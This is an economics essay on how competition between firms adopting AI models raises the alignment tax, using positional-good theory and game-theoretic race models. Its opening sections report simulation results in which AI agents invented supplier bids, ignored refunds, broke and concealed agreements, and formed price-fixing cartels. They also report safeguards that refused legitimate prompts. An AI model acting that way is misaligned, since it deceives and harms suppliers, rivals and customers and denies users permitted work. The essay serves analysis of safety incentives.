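# Competitive Pressure to Adopt the Newest AI Model and Its Effect on the Alignment Tax

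## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that use AI can usually choose among several models. Suppose a company that runs vending machines wants an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) to set prices, buy stock and answer complaints. One model earns more money. Another earns slightly less, but it rarely lies to suppliers or ignores a customer who deserves a refund. A competing operator can buy the same two models. Both operators might prefer the honest model but still buy the other, because neither wants to fall behind. Whether competition affects firms this way is an open question, as is whether it makes the honest model more expensive to choose.

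Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, has simulated something close to this choice. In its Vending-Bench test, three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that each model was told to make more money than the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The Japanese technology outlet TechFeed counted 11 agreements that Opus 5 broke with its rivals, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot's Kimi K3. This doesn't prove that the misconduct earned the money, since a more capable model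 might also have come first honestly. But an operator who looked only at the final balances would have picked Opus 5.

### What alignment costs

People who work on AI safety call a model aligned, roughly, if it reliably does what its users and the public would want, even when nobody checks. The alignment tax is whatever a firm gives up in performance, money or time by using an aligned AI system instead of a less aligned one. The wiki entry *alignment tax* on LessWrong, an online forum for the field, describes two extremes. With "No Tax", the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, reality probably falls somewhere in between.

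Their definition compares an aligned system with an unaligned alternative. A firm choosing a model can rarely make that comparison cleanly, because the two finished products it sees differ in price, speed and other ways as well as in behavior. The alignment tax it considers is therefore a rougher estimate than what a laboratory can measure.

Paul Christiano's *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) distinguishes between paying the alignment tax and reducing it, either by putting more work into kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. An entry on the EA Forum further distinguishes between persuading individual actors to pay and arranging coordination so that a whole group pays together. That difference is large for competing firms, because a vending operator who pays the tax falls behind the rival across the street unless the rival pays it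 too.

Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, split the tax by the form it takes. His essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, from around the start of 2023, names these kinds:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the more aligned one scores less than Z, the difference is the tax on that capability.
- A development tax is what the provider (the company that develops the model and supplies it) spends on aligning it: researchers' time, computing power, pay for the people who rate its answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5–20% of what it had cost to develop GPT-3, the model underneath.
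- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. That took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and about three by the time Leike wrote.

An adopter is a firm or public body that uses a model in its work. The performance tax, or performance gap, is the part of the alignment tax that affects adopters directly, because it gives them worse results on their own tasks. The development tax affects them only through a higher price, if the provider passes the cost on. The delay affects them only by making them wait for a model that they cannot yet buy and may not know about.

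Leike also proposed expressing the performance tax in money, by counting the extra computing power the aligned model needs per use to recover the score it lost. A model that has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's figure is 40%, which includes the one answer the model would have written anyway.) An adopter can sometimes close a performance gap by paying for this extra computing.

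Leike expected customers to react quickly to even small taxes. Firms that use a model through a provider's interface can easily switch to another, so he thought a 10% performance tax might drive many of them away. His example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted. He warned that this was only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

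A more recent case is Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers found the model refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Safeguards that stop users from misusing a model differ from the model's own good behavior, but an adopter loses the same work whichever one causes a legitimate request to fail.

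The tax can also be negative, meaning that an alignment measure can make a model more useful overall. InstructGPT is the standard example. On prompts from OpenAI's own users, human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a plain GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the larger model had worked examples to copy. The plain model had been trained only to continue text, not to help users. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, disputes LessWrong's view that zero is the best case.

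It is less clear how far this applies to other kinds of alignment. A customer notices helpfulness at once, but a trial may never show whether a model is honest towards suppliers or behaves well when nobody checks. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* predicts that safety will become critical to usefulness as models act more as agents, but adds that AI is moving faster than markets can adapt. A vending operator, for example, might only learn that honesty was worth paying for after losing a supplier over an invented bid.

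### What firms compete on

How much a given alignment tax hurts an adopter depends on what wins business in its market. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes between performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks at least as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive if it costs less to build or run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready before its rivals or not much later. Most competitions depend on some mixture of the three. A law firm bidding for a large case competes mainly on performance, a call centre on cost, and a company launching a new kind of app perhaps on date.

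The mix of quality and price competition a firm faces affects which model it chooses, as two Anthropic models from the summer of 2026 illustrate. On CursorBench 3.2, a programming test from the coding-software company Cursor, Claude Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32 a task and Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A firm that competes purely on quality might pay about double for the extra half point, while one that sells cheap software would choose Opus 5.

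Opus 5 was also the newer of the two, so the newest model was not the most capable on this test. But Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests agents on games they have never played, while the next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. For an adopter, the most capable model is the one that does best on the adopter's own tasks. That is often the latest release, but a firm that switches on release day may gain nothing on the work it does.

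Kokotajlo applied his distinctions to a puzzle similar to the vending operator's. If aligned AI systems have to compete with unaligned ones, some unaligned systems will cut corners that the aligned ones will not, which should give them an edge. This is more worrying the fiercer the competition on cost and performance. He also pointed out that the gains from cutting corners may be small, in which case only extremely intense competition would be a problem. Competition on date has mixed effects. Aligning a system takes time, so a rush is dangerous, but when nobody is in a hurry, small differences in cost and performance have longer to outweigh luck. A measured alignment tax is therefore of little use for predicting what adopters will do until one also knows how hard they are competing, and on what.

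Ranking models by alignment is harder than ranking them by balance. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models and a better overall misalignment score than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Five days later Andon Labs published the vending results, which did not match. TechFeed attributes the mismatch to method, since Anthropic ran its audit in a standard testing environment while Andon Labs simulated a year of business. Opus 5 could be defended on the grounds that it knew the business was a simulation, but Andon Labs' Petersson says nobody has established that models distinguish a benchmark from real operations the way people distinguish a video game from life. An adopter looking for the best-aligned model may therefore get different answers from two competent testers.

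### The argument in four claims

The case for thinking that competition pushes adopters towards less aligned models comes down to four claims.

1. Adopters gain from relative performance, that is, from doing better than their rivals as well as from doing well in themselves.
2. The most capable model on the market is not the best-aligned one.
3. Much of the harm that a misaligned model does falls on somebody other than the adopter, or nobody sees it.
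4. What adopters demand changes what providers build.

If relative performance does matter this much, capable AI is partly a positional good, meaning that its value to its owner depends strongly on what others have. The second claim can be true one month and false the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 had returned to deceptive negotiating tactics that the earlier Opus 4.8 had largely dropped, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in some of the company's other business simulations. If a provider had kept the better conduct while raising capability, adopters would have faced no trade-off.

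The vending test also contains a small example of harm to others. Opus 5 dropped its agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. An operator running Opus 5 would have borne none of that loss. An adopter's private share of harm is the fraction of the harm that the adopter itself bears.

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a larger version of the problem in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, AI agents divert computing capacity from their owners' work to a task nobody authorised, and the more they divert, the more likely a loss that hits every firm becomes. Each owner has a reason to care about diversion because it loses output when its own agent diverts capacity. But when deciding how much AI to install, each owner takes the common risk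 as given and ignores its own contribution to it.

Unseen harm is different because it may fall on the adopter itself. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its systems had hidden errors, as The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported. A hidden error can seriously harm an adopter and still not affect which model it buys next.

The argument does not need all four claims. It needs a reward for relative performance, because without one a firm might still choose badly, but not because of competition. It also needs the most capable model to differ from the best-aligned one, because otherwise the firm has no choice to make. Beyond these, it needs either a low private share of harm or very strong positional competition, as an invented example shows. Suppose the more capable model would bring a firm an extra $1 million a year, and its misconduct would do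 $1.5 million of harm. A firm that sees and pays for all of the harm buys the aligned model. A firm that pays for half of it, $750,000, comes out $250,000 ahead with the capable one. Now suppose the firm pays for all of the harm, but its rival already runs the capable model, and not matching it would cost the firm a further $800,000 in lost customers. The capable model is then worth $1.8 million to the firm against $1.5 million of harm, so the firm buys it knowing that it will pay for all of the harm.

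In the example, the performance gap between the two models stays the same, but competition makes the aligned one cost its user $800,000 more to choose. The gap could also widen if providers put their effort into what sells. Leike's essay describes the first step of that process, in which aligned models lose market share and providers have less reason to use alignment techniques. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model in which AI systems multiply according to their success, gives a condition for the opposite outcome. Selection favours full alignment whenever rB ≥ c, where c is what alignment costs a system in replication and rB is the extra reward that an aligned system can expect from people. If that reward is money from adopters who pay only for results on their own tasks, it may leave much of the cost uncovered.

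## Positional goods and the two-firm choice

Economists first worked out the theory of relative position for people who compete over houses, beaches and good jobs. Fred Hirsch, a British economist, coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he tried to explain why people still wanted economic growth although its results kept disappointing them. Part of his explanation was that the supply of some things people want doesn't grow with the economy. Factories can make more shirts every year, but nobody can add more seafront, and a company needs only so many directors. As people get richer, they bid against one another for these things, and much of the extra effort cancels out. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), the Harvard Crimson's review of the book, likens this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better, and soon everyone is on tiptoe.

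Hirsch never concisely defined "positional good", and later writers have used the term differently. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. The economist Robert Frank, whose usage now dominates economics, means a good whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift mean a good whose value depends on its owner's place in the distribution of that good. Their main examples, such as education and legal representation, are useful largely for outcompeting others.

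A provider can sell the same AI model to every firm in a market, so the model isn't scarce in Hirsch's sense. But the number of customers and contracts that the firms want is nearly fixed, at least in the short run. The model is a means of winning them, as a degree is a means of winning a job. Hirsch described how, as more people obtain degrees, employers raise their requirements and applicants study for longer to get jobs that once required less education. Likewise, if every law firm in a city buys the most capable model, the city still has about the same number of large cases to share out. The problem is milder in a fast-growing market, where a firm can gain customers without taking them from anyone.

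### Helmets, houses and dangerous jobs

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling showed how people can get stuck in a contest that none of them likes. He begins with a *Newsweek* report on Teddy Green, an ice hockey player who had suffered a brain injury from a stick. Players gave the magazine several reasons for not wearing helmets. Bobby Hull cited vanity, while others thought a helmet would make them play worse or feared that opponents would laugh at them. One admitted that it was foolish, but said "I don't—because the other guys don't", and added that nobody would mind if the league forced them all. Another player, Don Awrey, was so shocked by Green's injury that he promised to wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he didn't. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favour a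 helmet rule when they vote in secret.

Schelling calls a choice's effect on other people's payoffs an externality, and its effect on the chooser's own payoff an internality. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has one choice that is better for him whatever the other does, but it harms the other player more than it benefits the one who makes it. If both players do what is best for themselves, both therefore end up worse off than if they had both done the opposite.

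In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank asks the reader to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. He then offers a choice between four weeks of holiday where others have six, and two weeks where others have one. Most people say they would take the four weeks. Housing is more positional than holidays, so people who can trade one for the other work too much, giving up holidays to buy too much house.

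Frank compares this to two countries dividing their money between weapons and domestic consumption. Having less to consume than a rival is unpleasant, but having fewer weapons could end a country's independence, so both countries overspend on weapons and neither is safer. He adds that if relative position mattered equally for both, there would be no arms race, because the pain of consuming less than the rival would exactly offset the attraction of having more weapons.

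Frank (2024) argues in *Should regulators care that we buy so many things we wish did not exist?* that workplace safety fits the pattern. A parent takes a riskier job for the extra pay, which helps the family bid for a house near a better school. When other parents do the same, house prices near the good schools rise, half of all children still attend schools in the bottom half, and the parents are left with the riskier jobs. Parents give up safety for income because safety is less positional. Having a safer workplace than the neighbours does not help a child get into a better school, as earning more than them does.

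In 2001 Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to quantify this. The US government valued a statistical life, roughly the amount worth spending to prevent one expected death, at about $4 million. They recommended between $4.7 million and $7 million, arguing that a worker values a rise in everybody's safety more than a rise he alone pays for.

### Two firms and two models

When a firm chooses an AI model, alignment corresponds to the safe job and performance to income. Suppose two rival firms can each run either of two models. The capable model scores 100 on the firms' work and the aligned one scores 95, so the performance gap, g, is 5. Each point of performance is worth 1 to a firm whatever its rival does. Because customers move to the better service, a firm also gains r for each point by which it leads its rival and loses r for each point by which it trails. Let r be 2. The capable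 model's misconduct does harm H = 10, and the firm using it bears a share s of that harm. Let s be 1 for now, so that the firm bears all of it.

A firm that moves from the aligned model to the capable one gains 5 from better work and 10 from its improved position, and it pays 10 for the harm. In general, a firm picks the capable model if

(1 + r)g > sH

which here means 15 > 10. The rival's choice doesn't appear in the formula. If the rival runs the aligned model, switching creates a lead of 5 points, and if the rival runs the capable one, switching removes a deficit of 5 points. Both are worth 10. The payoffs are as follows, with the firm's own payoff given first.

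| | Rival runs the aligned model | Rival runs the capable model |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm runs the aligned model** | 95, 95 | 85, 100 |
| **Firm runs the capable model** | 100, 85 | 90, 90 |

Each firm does 5 better with the capable model whatever the other does, so both run it and each gets 90. Each would get 95 if neither did. In Schelling's terms, the internality of switching is a gain of 5 and the externality is a loss of 10, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

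Competition has tripled the alignment tax as the firm experiences it, because a firm that chooses the aligned model gives up 15 points' worth of results instead of the 5 it would give up without a rival. The firm already pays for all the harm, but damages would have to exceed one and a half times the harm before either firm preferred the aligned model.

The trap depends on how much a lead is worth. If r is below 1, the capable model brings in less than 10, and both firms choose the aligned one on their own. A smaller performance gap creates the trap only if competition is fiercer. With a gap of 1 instead of 5, r would have to exceed 9.

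A firm can also make a bad choice of model without competitive pressure. Suppose r is 0, so the firm doesn't care about its rival, and it pays for 40% of the harm. The capable model gains the firm 5 and costs it 4, so the firm picks it and leaves outsiders with a loss of 6. This is an ordinary externality, like smoke from the only factory in a town. Somebody who saw only what the firm bought couldn't tell this case from the first one, but the remedies differ. Making the firm pay for more than half the harm fixes the ordinary externality but does nothing about the positional trap.

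When competition is strong and the firms bear a low share of the harm, they differ from the hockey players, who would vote for a helmet rule. With r at 2 and s at 0.4, both firms run the capable model and get 96 each, more than the 95 each would get if both ran the aligned one, so neither has a reason to vote for a rule against the capable model. Firms want such a rule only if the harm they bear exceeds what the performance gap is worth to them, which in this example means bearing more than half of the harm. Otherwise, the demand for a rule has to come from the people who bear the rest of the harm.

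Frank's condition about equal sensitivity fits into the same formula. Suppose customers also compare the firms on harm, so that a firm loses a further q for each point of harm that it bears and its rival avoids. It then picks the capable model only if (1 + r)g > (1 + q)sH. If q equals r, the firm chooses as it would with no rival. But the firms can escape the trap even if alignment is less positional than performance. In the original example, the harm is twice as large as the performance gap, so the trap disappears once q passes 0.5, a quarter of r.

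### More firms, and leads that are worth more than lags

Schelling also defined a number k, the smallest number of players who can benefit by restraining themselves even when no one else does. Suppose eleven firms compete on the terms above, and each firm's lead is measured against the average of its ten rivals. If all of them run the capable model, each gets 90. If six switch to the aligned model, those six still get 90. If seven switch, they get 91 each, and the four that stay with the capable model get 97. An agreement among seven firms is therefore worth having, but every member would do better outside it, which is why Schelling describes the members as benefiting while resenting the free riders.

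Such an agreement also requires firms to know which models the others are running. Schelling distinguishes choices that anyone can see, such as snow tires, from choices that people can hide or can't prove, and notes that enforcement usually depends on this difference. Anyone at a game can see who is wearing a helmet, but a firm can't easily tell which model a competitor's customer-service agent runs on, and the competitor may have changed it last week.

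The dilemma also softens if falling behind hurts a firm more than pulling ahead helps it. Suppose each point of lead is worth only 0.5 to a firm, while it still loses 2 for each point behind, perhaps because customers ignore a slightly better service but abandon a noticeably worse one. A firm whose rival runs the aligned model would now gain 7.5 and lose 10 by switching to the capable one, so it would not switch. If its rival had already switched, it would follow. The outcome is therefore stable whether both firms run the aligned model or both run the capable one. Schelling discusses cases like this, in which neither side needs to be coerced and it may be enough for each to expect the other to make the better choice.

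If the numbers are reversed, each point of lead is worth 2 and each point of lag takes away only 0.5. This might happen where the top firm takes most of the market and the rest share what remains. One firm then runs the capable model and gets 100. The other gets 92.5 if it stays with the aligned model, but only 90 if it matches its rival. This kind of competition leads the firms to choose different models. Economic models of deployment timing also include when each firm moves, which these tables leave out.

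Schelling adds that a rule might work better than expected from the payoffs because it can change them. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks that of a baseball player whose league requires one for batting. Similarly, a manager who picks the slower, more honest model might have to defend the decision to shareholders unless a rule requires it.

### What customers gain

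The table leaves out customers, who may benefit even when neither firm gains an advantage over the other. This makes the firms' race different from the circus crowd, where nobody is better off once everyone stands on tiptoe. If two rival law firms both buy the better model, their clients may get better contracts.

Suppose customers gain c, net of price, from each firm that runs the capable model. Society then gains 5 + c from each adoption and loses 10, so adoption is good for society if c is more than 5, even though both firms would prefer that neither had adopted. If c is 8 and both adopt, each firm loses 5 and its customers gain 8. An agreement to stay with the aligned model would then protect the firms at their customers' expense, and their complaints about an unwinnable race would amount to a wish for less competition. The table shows that the firms would like such an agreement, but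 it can't show by itself that competition does damage. Whether anyone else should want the agreement depends on c and H, which are both hard to measure.

Firms differ in an important way from the consumers Frank had in mind, because when firms all buy better models, their customers usually get better work. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004), job candidates all buy more expensive suits for interviews, but each has the same chance of the job as before, and the employer gains little. Frank's conclusion that competitors waste what they spend therefore doesn't apply to firms without a separate argument that the customers' gain is small or that the harm is large.

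### The objections to Frank

Frank wants governments to slow spending races with a steeply progressive tax on consumption. Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, accept that positional scarcity is real, but they argue that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that he overstates the case for government action. They list assumptions behind his case that they consider shaky. One is that comparisons of happiness over time are useful, which hardly matters for firms that count their payoffs in money. Another, that winner-take-all markets are widespread, matters a good deal for AI adopters because it bears on the size of r, which surely varies. A regional hospital with no competitor within fifty miles may have an r close to zero, while two online travel agents selling identical flights may have a very high one.

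Kashdan and Klein also question whether voluntary arrangements fail to deal with such externalities. In *Frank Folds*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people compare themselves mostly with those nearby, so firms, clubs and homeowners' associations already handle most of the problem and leave little for public policy. A reviewer of Frank's book *The Darwin Economy* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds the hockey argument convincing because a league that requires helmets is a private association, and players who dislike its rules can leave. The reviewer objects to moving from a league's rule to a federal tax.

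This is a good objection to Frank's tax, but it is less reassuring about AI models. A hockey league can enforce a helmet rule because all the rivals play in it and it can keep a player without a helmet off the ice. Two vending operators belong to no organisation that can stop either from buying a model. A trade association could try, but its members can leave and keep competing, while a hockey player who leaves the league can't.

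A separate objection concerns Frank and Sunstein's conclusion that the benefits of health and safety rules may be up to twice what analysts normally count. *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, a reply to them, argues that the size and even the direction of this correction are ambiguous. Frank and Sunstein's result assumes that people like others to become worse off, and that they compare incomes more than they compare health and safety at work. Their estimates imply that a worker should be willing to spend $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop his coworkers from getting the same raise. The reply concedes that some people might do that, but argues that others would pay to see their coworkers earn more.

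If customers compared firms only on safety, competition would push firms towards too much caution. Suppose the capable model adds 5 points of performance and its harm is only 3, with r = 0 and q = 2. A firm then weighs a gain of 5 against a loss of 9 and keeps the aligned model, although the capable one is better even after counting all the harm. Competition can therefore favour either model, depending on whether performance or safety is more positional, which is an empirical question.

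### Is safety less positional?

Hanson had accused Frank of having no evidence that the activities he wants to tax are more positional than the ones he wants to subsidise. He then looked for evidence himself and, in *Mea Culpa*, also on Overcoming Bias, listed four surveys that provide some. *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005) found health and safety among the least positional matters in its survey. *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) gave a random sample of Swedes choices between hypothetical situations and found that income and cars were highly positional on average, in contrast to leisure and car safety. A 2003 version of the study, by Martinsson and colleagues, had suggested that leisure and car safety might not be positional at all.

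The contrast between cars and car safety is striking because buyers get both in the same purchase. Frank had suggested a reason long before, in *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods*. He observed that people know what kind of car their acquaintances drive, but not what kind of insurance they buy. A neighbour can likewise admire a car without knowing how it would do in a crash.

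In the surveys, however, goods can be partly positional. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Alpizar (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, found that relative position matters even for holidays and insurance, and that the absolute amount matters even for cars and housing. These surveys record what people say about imaginary worlds. A reader who commented on Hanson's post took the results seriously but wanted somebody to check them against what people do.

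These surveys support Frank's account of workers fairly well. They are a poor guide to firms, because a good can be positional for the company that sells it even if it isn't positional for the person who buys it. A driver may not care whether his car is safer than his neighbour's. But if he cares about surviving a crash, he will compare two cars in the showroom and buy the safer one. The manufacturer of the other car loses the sale, so it has good reason to care about relative safety. A firm's q depends on whether its customers value safety and can see it before they buy. Experiments on how people adopt AI when they have rivals should be more informative about r and q than surveys about cars.

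### Rewards without envy

The economist David Friedman objected that if people cared so much about relative position, the rich should want to grind down the poor. Friedman (2010) published Frank's answer on his blog. Frank wrote that caring about one's position doesn't mean enjoying other people's poverty. If it did, middle-income people would spend long hours observing poor neighbourhoods to feel better about themselves. He also said that people compare themselves with those close to them. Friedman's prediction does hold for firms, since a shop benefits when the shop next door gets worse. In the worked example, a firm gains 2 for every point its rival loses. Firms' comparisons are also local, in that only competitors for the same customers count.

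Other critics say that governments shouldn't base policy on envy. Frank replies that envy has little to do with it, because many important rewards depend on relative position. His best example is the weight of cars. A family that buys a 2,500-pound Honda Civic shares the road with Ford Excursions three times as heavy, and he estimates that the odds of dying in a collision are roughly five times higher if one of those large vehicles hits the car. The family may therefore buy something heavier without envying anybody, which makes the road a little more dangerous for the next family with a Civic. This answer is stronger for firms than for households, because a firm has no feelings and loses revenue when it falls behind.

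Critics have also pointed out that health care matters for its absolute quality. In *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply to ...*, which Friedman also published, Frank agrees and says he always has, because the demand for health and safety is among the least positional. His theory depends on this, since workers who competed over whose job was safest wouldn't give up safety for higher pay to bid for houses.

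Frank's case is weaker where he argues that positional concerns explain safety regulation better than anything else. He rejects the idea that powerful employers withhold safety, with the example of a metalworker who would give up $50 a week for a guard rail that costs $30 a week to maintain. If the employer installed the rail and cut the worker's pay by $40 a week, each would be $10 a week better off, so an employer who refused would forgo profit. He also rejects the idea that regulation protects workers who don't know the risks, since coal miners had watched relatives die of black lung disease for generations.

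Frank's two reasons for setting aside other explanations in the case of miners don't transfer well to AI. The metalworker and his employer can bargain because they deal with each other directly, but a supplier who loses a sale to an invented bid has no contract through which to pay the operator for a more honest model. And nobody has generations of experience with AI agents. An adopter that buys a less aligned model may therefore be in a positional trap, but it may also be passing the harm on to others or be unaware of it.

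Poor visibility also weakens the competitive force that could make alignment profitable. A vending operator's customers can see a lower price but not a lie told to a supplier. Even if most of them would prefer an honest operator, q stays close to zero until somebody tells them which operator is honest.

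## Economic models of competition and AI safety

In the two-firm example, both firms know what each model will do. A firm deciding whether to deploy a new AI system usually knows much less, and it can either learn by using the system or wait for someone else to find out. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, analyse that choice for two developers. Most economists who model AI safety write about developers, so their conclusions need some adjustment before they apply to firms that buy AI.

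### Deploying early, or letting a rival go first

Each firm has a technology that may be unsafe, and can release it now, release it one period later or never release it. A firm alone in the market earns a profit of 1 per period if its technology is safe. If the technology is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe that costs the firm L in liability and does damage D to society, where D is at least as large as L. Two firms that release in the same period split the market, so each gets half the profit or half the liability. A firm that releases now learns by the end of the period whether its technology was safe, and can withdraw it if it wasn't. A firm that waits can run a beta test, a trial before public release. A safe technology always passes the test, but an unsafe one may pass too.

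Choi and colleagues model competition through a first-mover advantage, in which a firm with a safe technology keeps more than half the market if its rival arrives a period later. They attribute this advantage to the data that early users generate, the usefulness of a good model in building the next one, and the cost of switching. They also assume that the two firms' risks are correlated. Developers now build most AI systems on a few foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), so if one firm's technology is unsafe, the other's is more likely to be unsafe too.

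The simplest case is a beta test that catches every unsafe technology. Releasing early then teaches a firm nothing that it wouldn't have learned by waiting. Suppose also that an untested release loses money on average, and call the expected loss E. Two firms that could coordinate would both wait. A firm acting alone also considers what it would gain by arriving first. If both periods count equally, this gain is

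P = (chance that both technologies are safe) × (early firm's market share − ½)

If P is greater than E, each firm releases early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If P is less than half of E, both wait. Between those values, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to, because the two firms would then split the expected loss. Both may therefore wait, or both may race to release early for fear of missing out.

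For example, suppose each technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe and the liability equals one period's profit, so that E is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. The early firm keeps 80% of the market. If the two risks are independent, both technologies are safe about 20% of the time, P is 0.06, and the firms rush only out of fear of missing out. If the two technologies share every flaw, both are safe 45% of the time and P is 0.135. Rushing is then each firm's best choice whatever the other does, and each expects to earn 0.175, compared with 0.225 if both waited. Correlation encourages rushing because arriving first benefits a firm only if its rival later releases a product that works. If the early firm kept only 60% of the market, P would be at most 0.045 and both firms would wait.

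When beta tests are weaker, firms may wait too long. If two firms share a technology, one firm's release shows both whether it is safe. Suppose the technology has a 60% chance of being unsafe, a beta test has a 75% chance of detecting the problem, and a firm that releases early keeps 60% of the market. Each firm then expects a payoff of 0.069 if both wait and 0.1 if both release now. But if only one releases now, the firm that waits expects 0.16, because it enters only after the technology has proved safe, and its rival expects 0.04. Both firms therefore wait, although each would earn more if they both released now.

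Firms that hold back in the hope of learning from a rival's release earn less than they could, but the public may prefer that they wait. In the same example, if a safe product is worth as much to consumers as to the firm, society does better when both firms wait, provided a catastrophe would do more harm than about 2.4 times one period's profit. Choi and colleagues show more generally that if the catastrophe would be bad enough and the two periods count about equally, it is best for society if no firm releases early.

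Choi and colleagues find that a firm with no rival makes the same decision as society would if its liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the full harm and C is what consumers gain from a safe product as a multiple of the firm's profit. This liability is less than the full harm because the firm doesn't collect all of the benefit either. Two competing firms with the same liability would jointly want what society wants, but each could still gain by pre-empting the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest weakening the first-mover advantage, for instance by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also suggest widening researchers' access to computing power and data, so that technologies differ more. They doubt that such measures would stop a race driven by fear of missing out, and think direct rules on risky deployments may be necessary.

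A law firm faces much the same decision when a provider releases a new model. The risks are more strongly correlated for adopters than for developers, because firms that buy the same model get the same flaws. The first-mover advantage is probably weaker. A law firm that switches three months before a rival is unlikely to gain a lasting lead in clients, though a travel app that learns its users' habits might. The race in the economic model also depends on an untested release being too risky for the firm's own good. If adopters bear little of the harm, the risk is worth taking for them, and both firms deploy at once, as they would if they coordinated. Competition is then not the reason for early deployment, even if it is too early for the public's good.

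Choi and colleagues also assume that one period of use reveals whether a technology is safe. That may be true when the harm is a catastrophe, but it is much less plausible for an agent that lies to suppliers. An operator who watched a competitor use such an agent for a year might learn that it was profitable but not that it lied. The firms in the model also can't spend more to make their technology safer, which is the choice that matters most in models of the race between AI laboratories.

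### Crowded markets

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

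The key condition in their model is a critical market size, the number of firms above which they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Below that number, each firm expects to benefit from achieving it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that firms keep racing because the others are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part.

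An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 60, and that otherwise whoever builds it earns 10. If one firm could decide whether anyone built AGI, it would decide against it, because it would expect 8 in profit and 12 in losses. But suppose nine rivals will build it anyway. The firm then expects to lose 12 even if it stays out. Joining gives it a one-in-ten chance at the expected profit of 8, which is worth 0.8, so it joins if its entry doesn't change the risk of catastrophe.

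The example depends mostly on that last condition. If the firm's entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 22%, the firm would lose 1.2 and gain 0.78 by joining, so it would stay out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the opposite extreme, in which the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so a worse catastrophe deters nobody. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a less bleak result for two firms that choose how fast to advance. According to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The risk of a shared disaster can therefore restrain a firm, but only to the extent that the firm's own conduct makes the disaster more likely.

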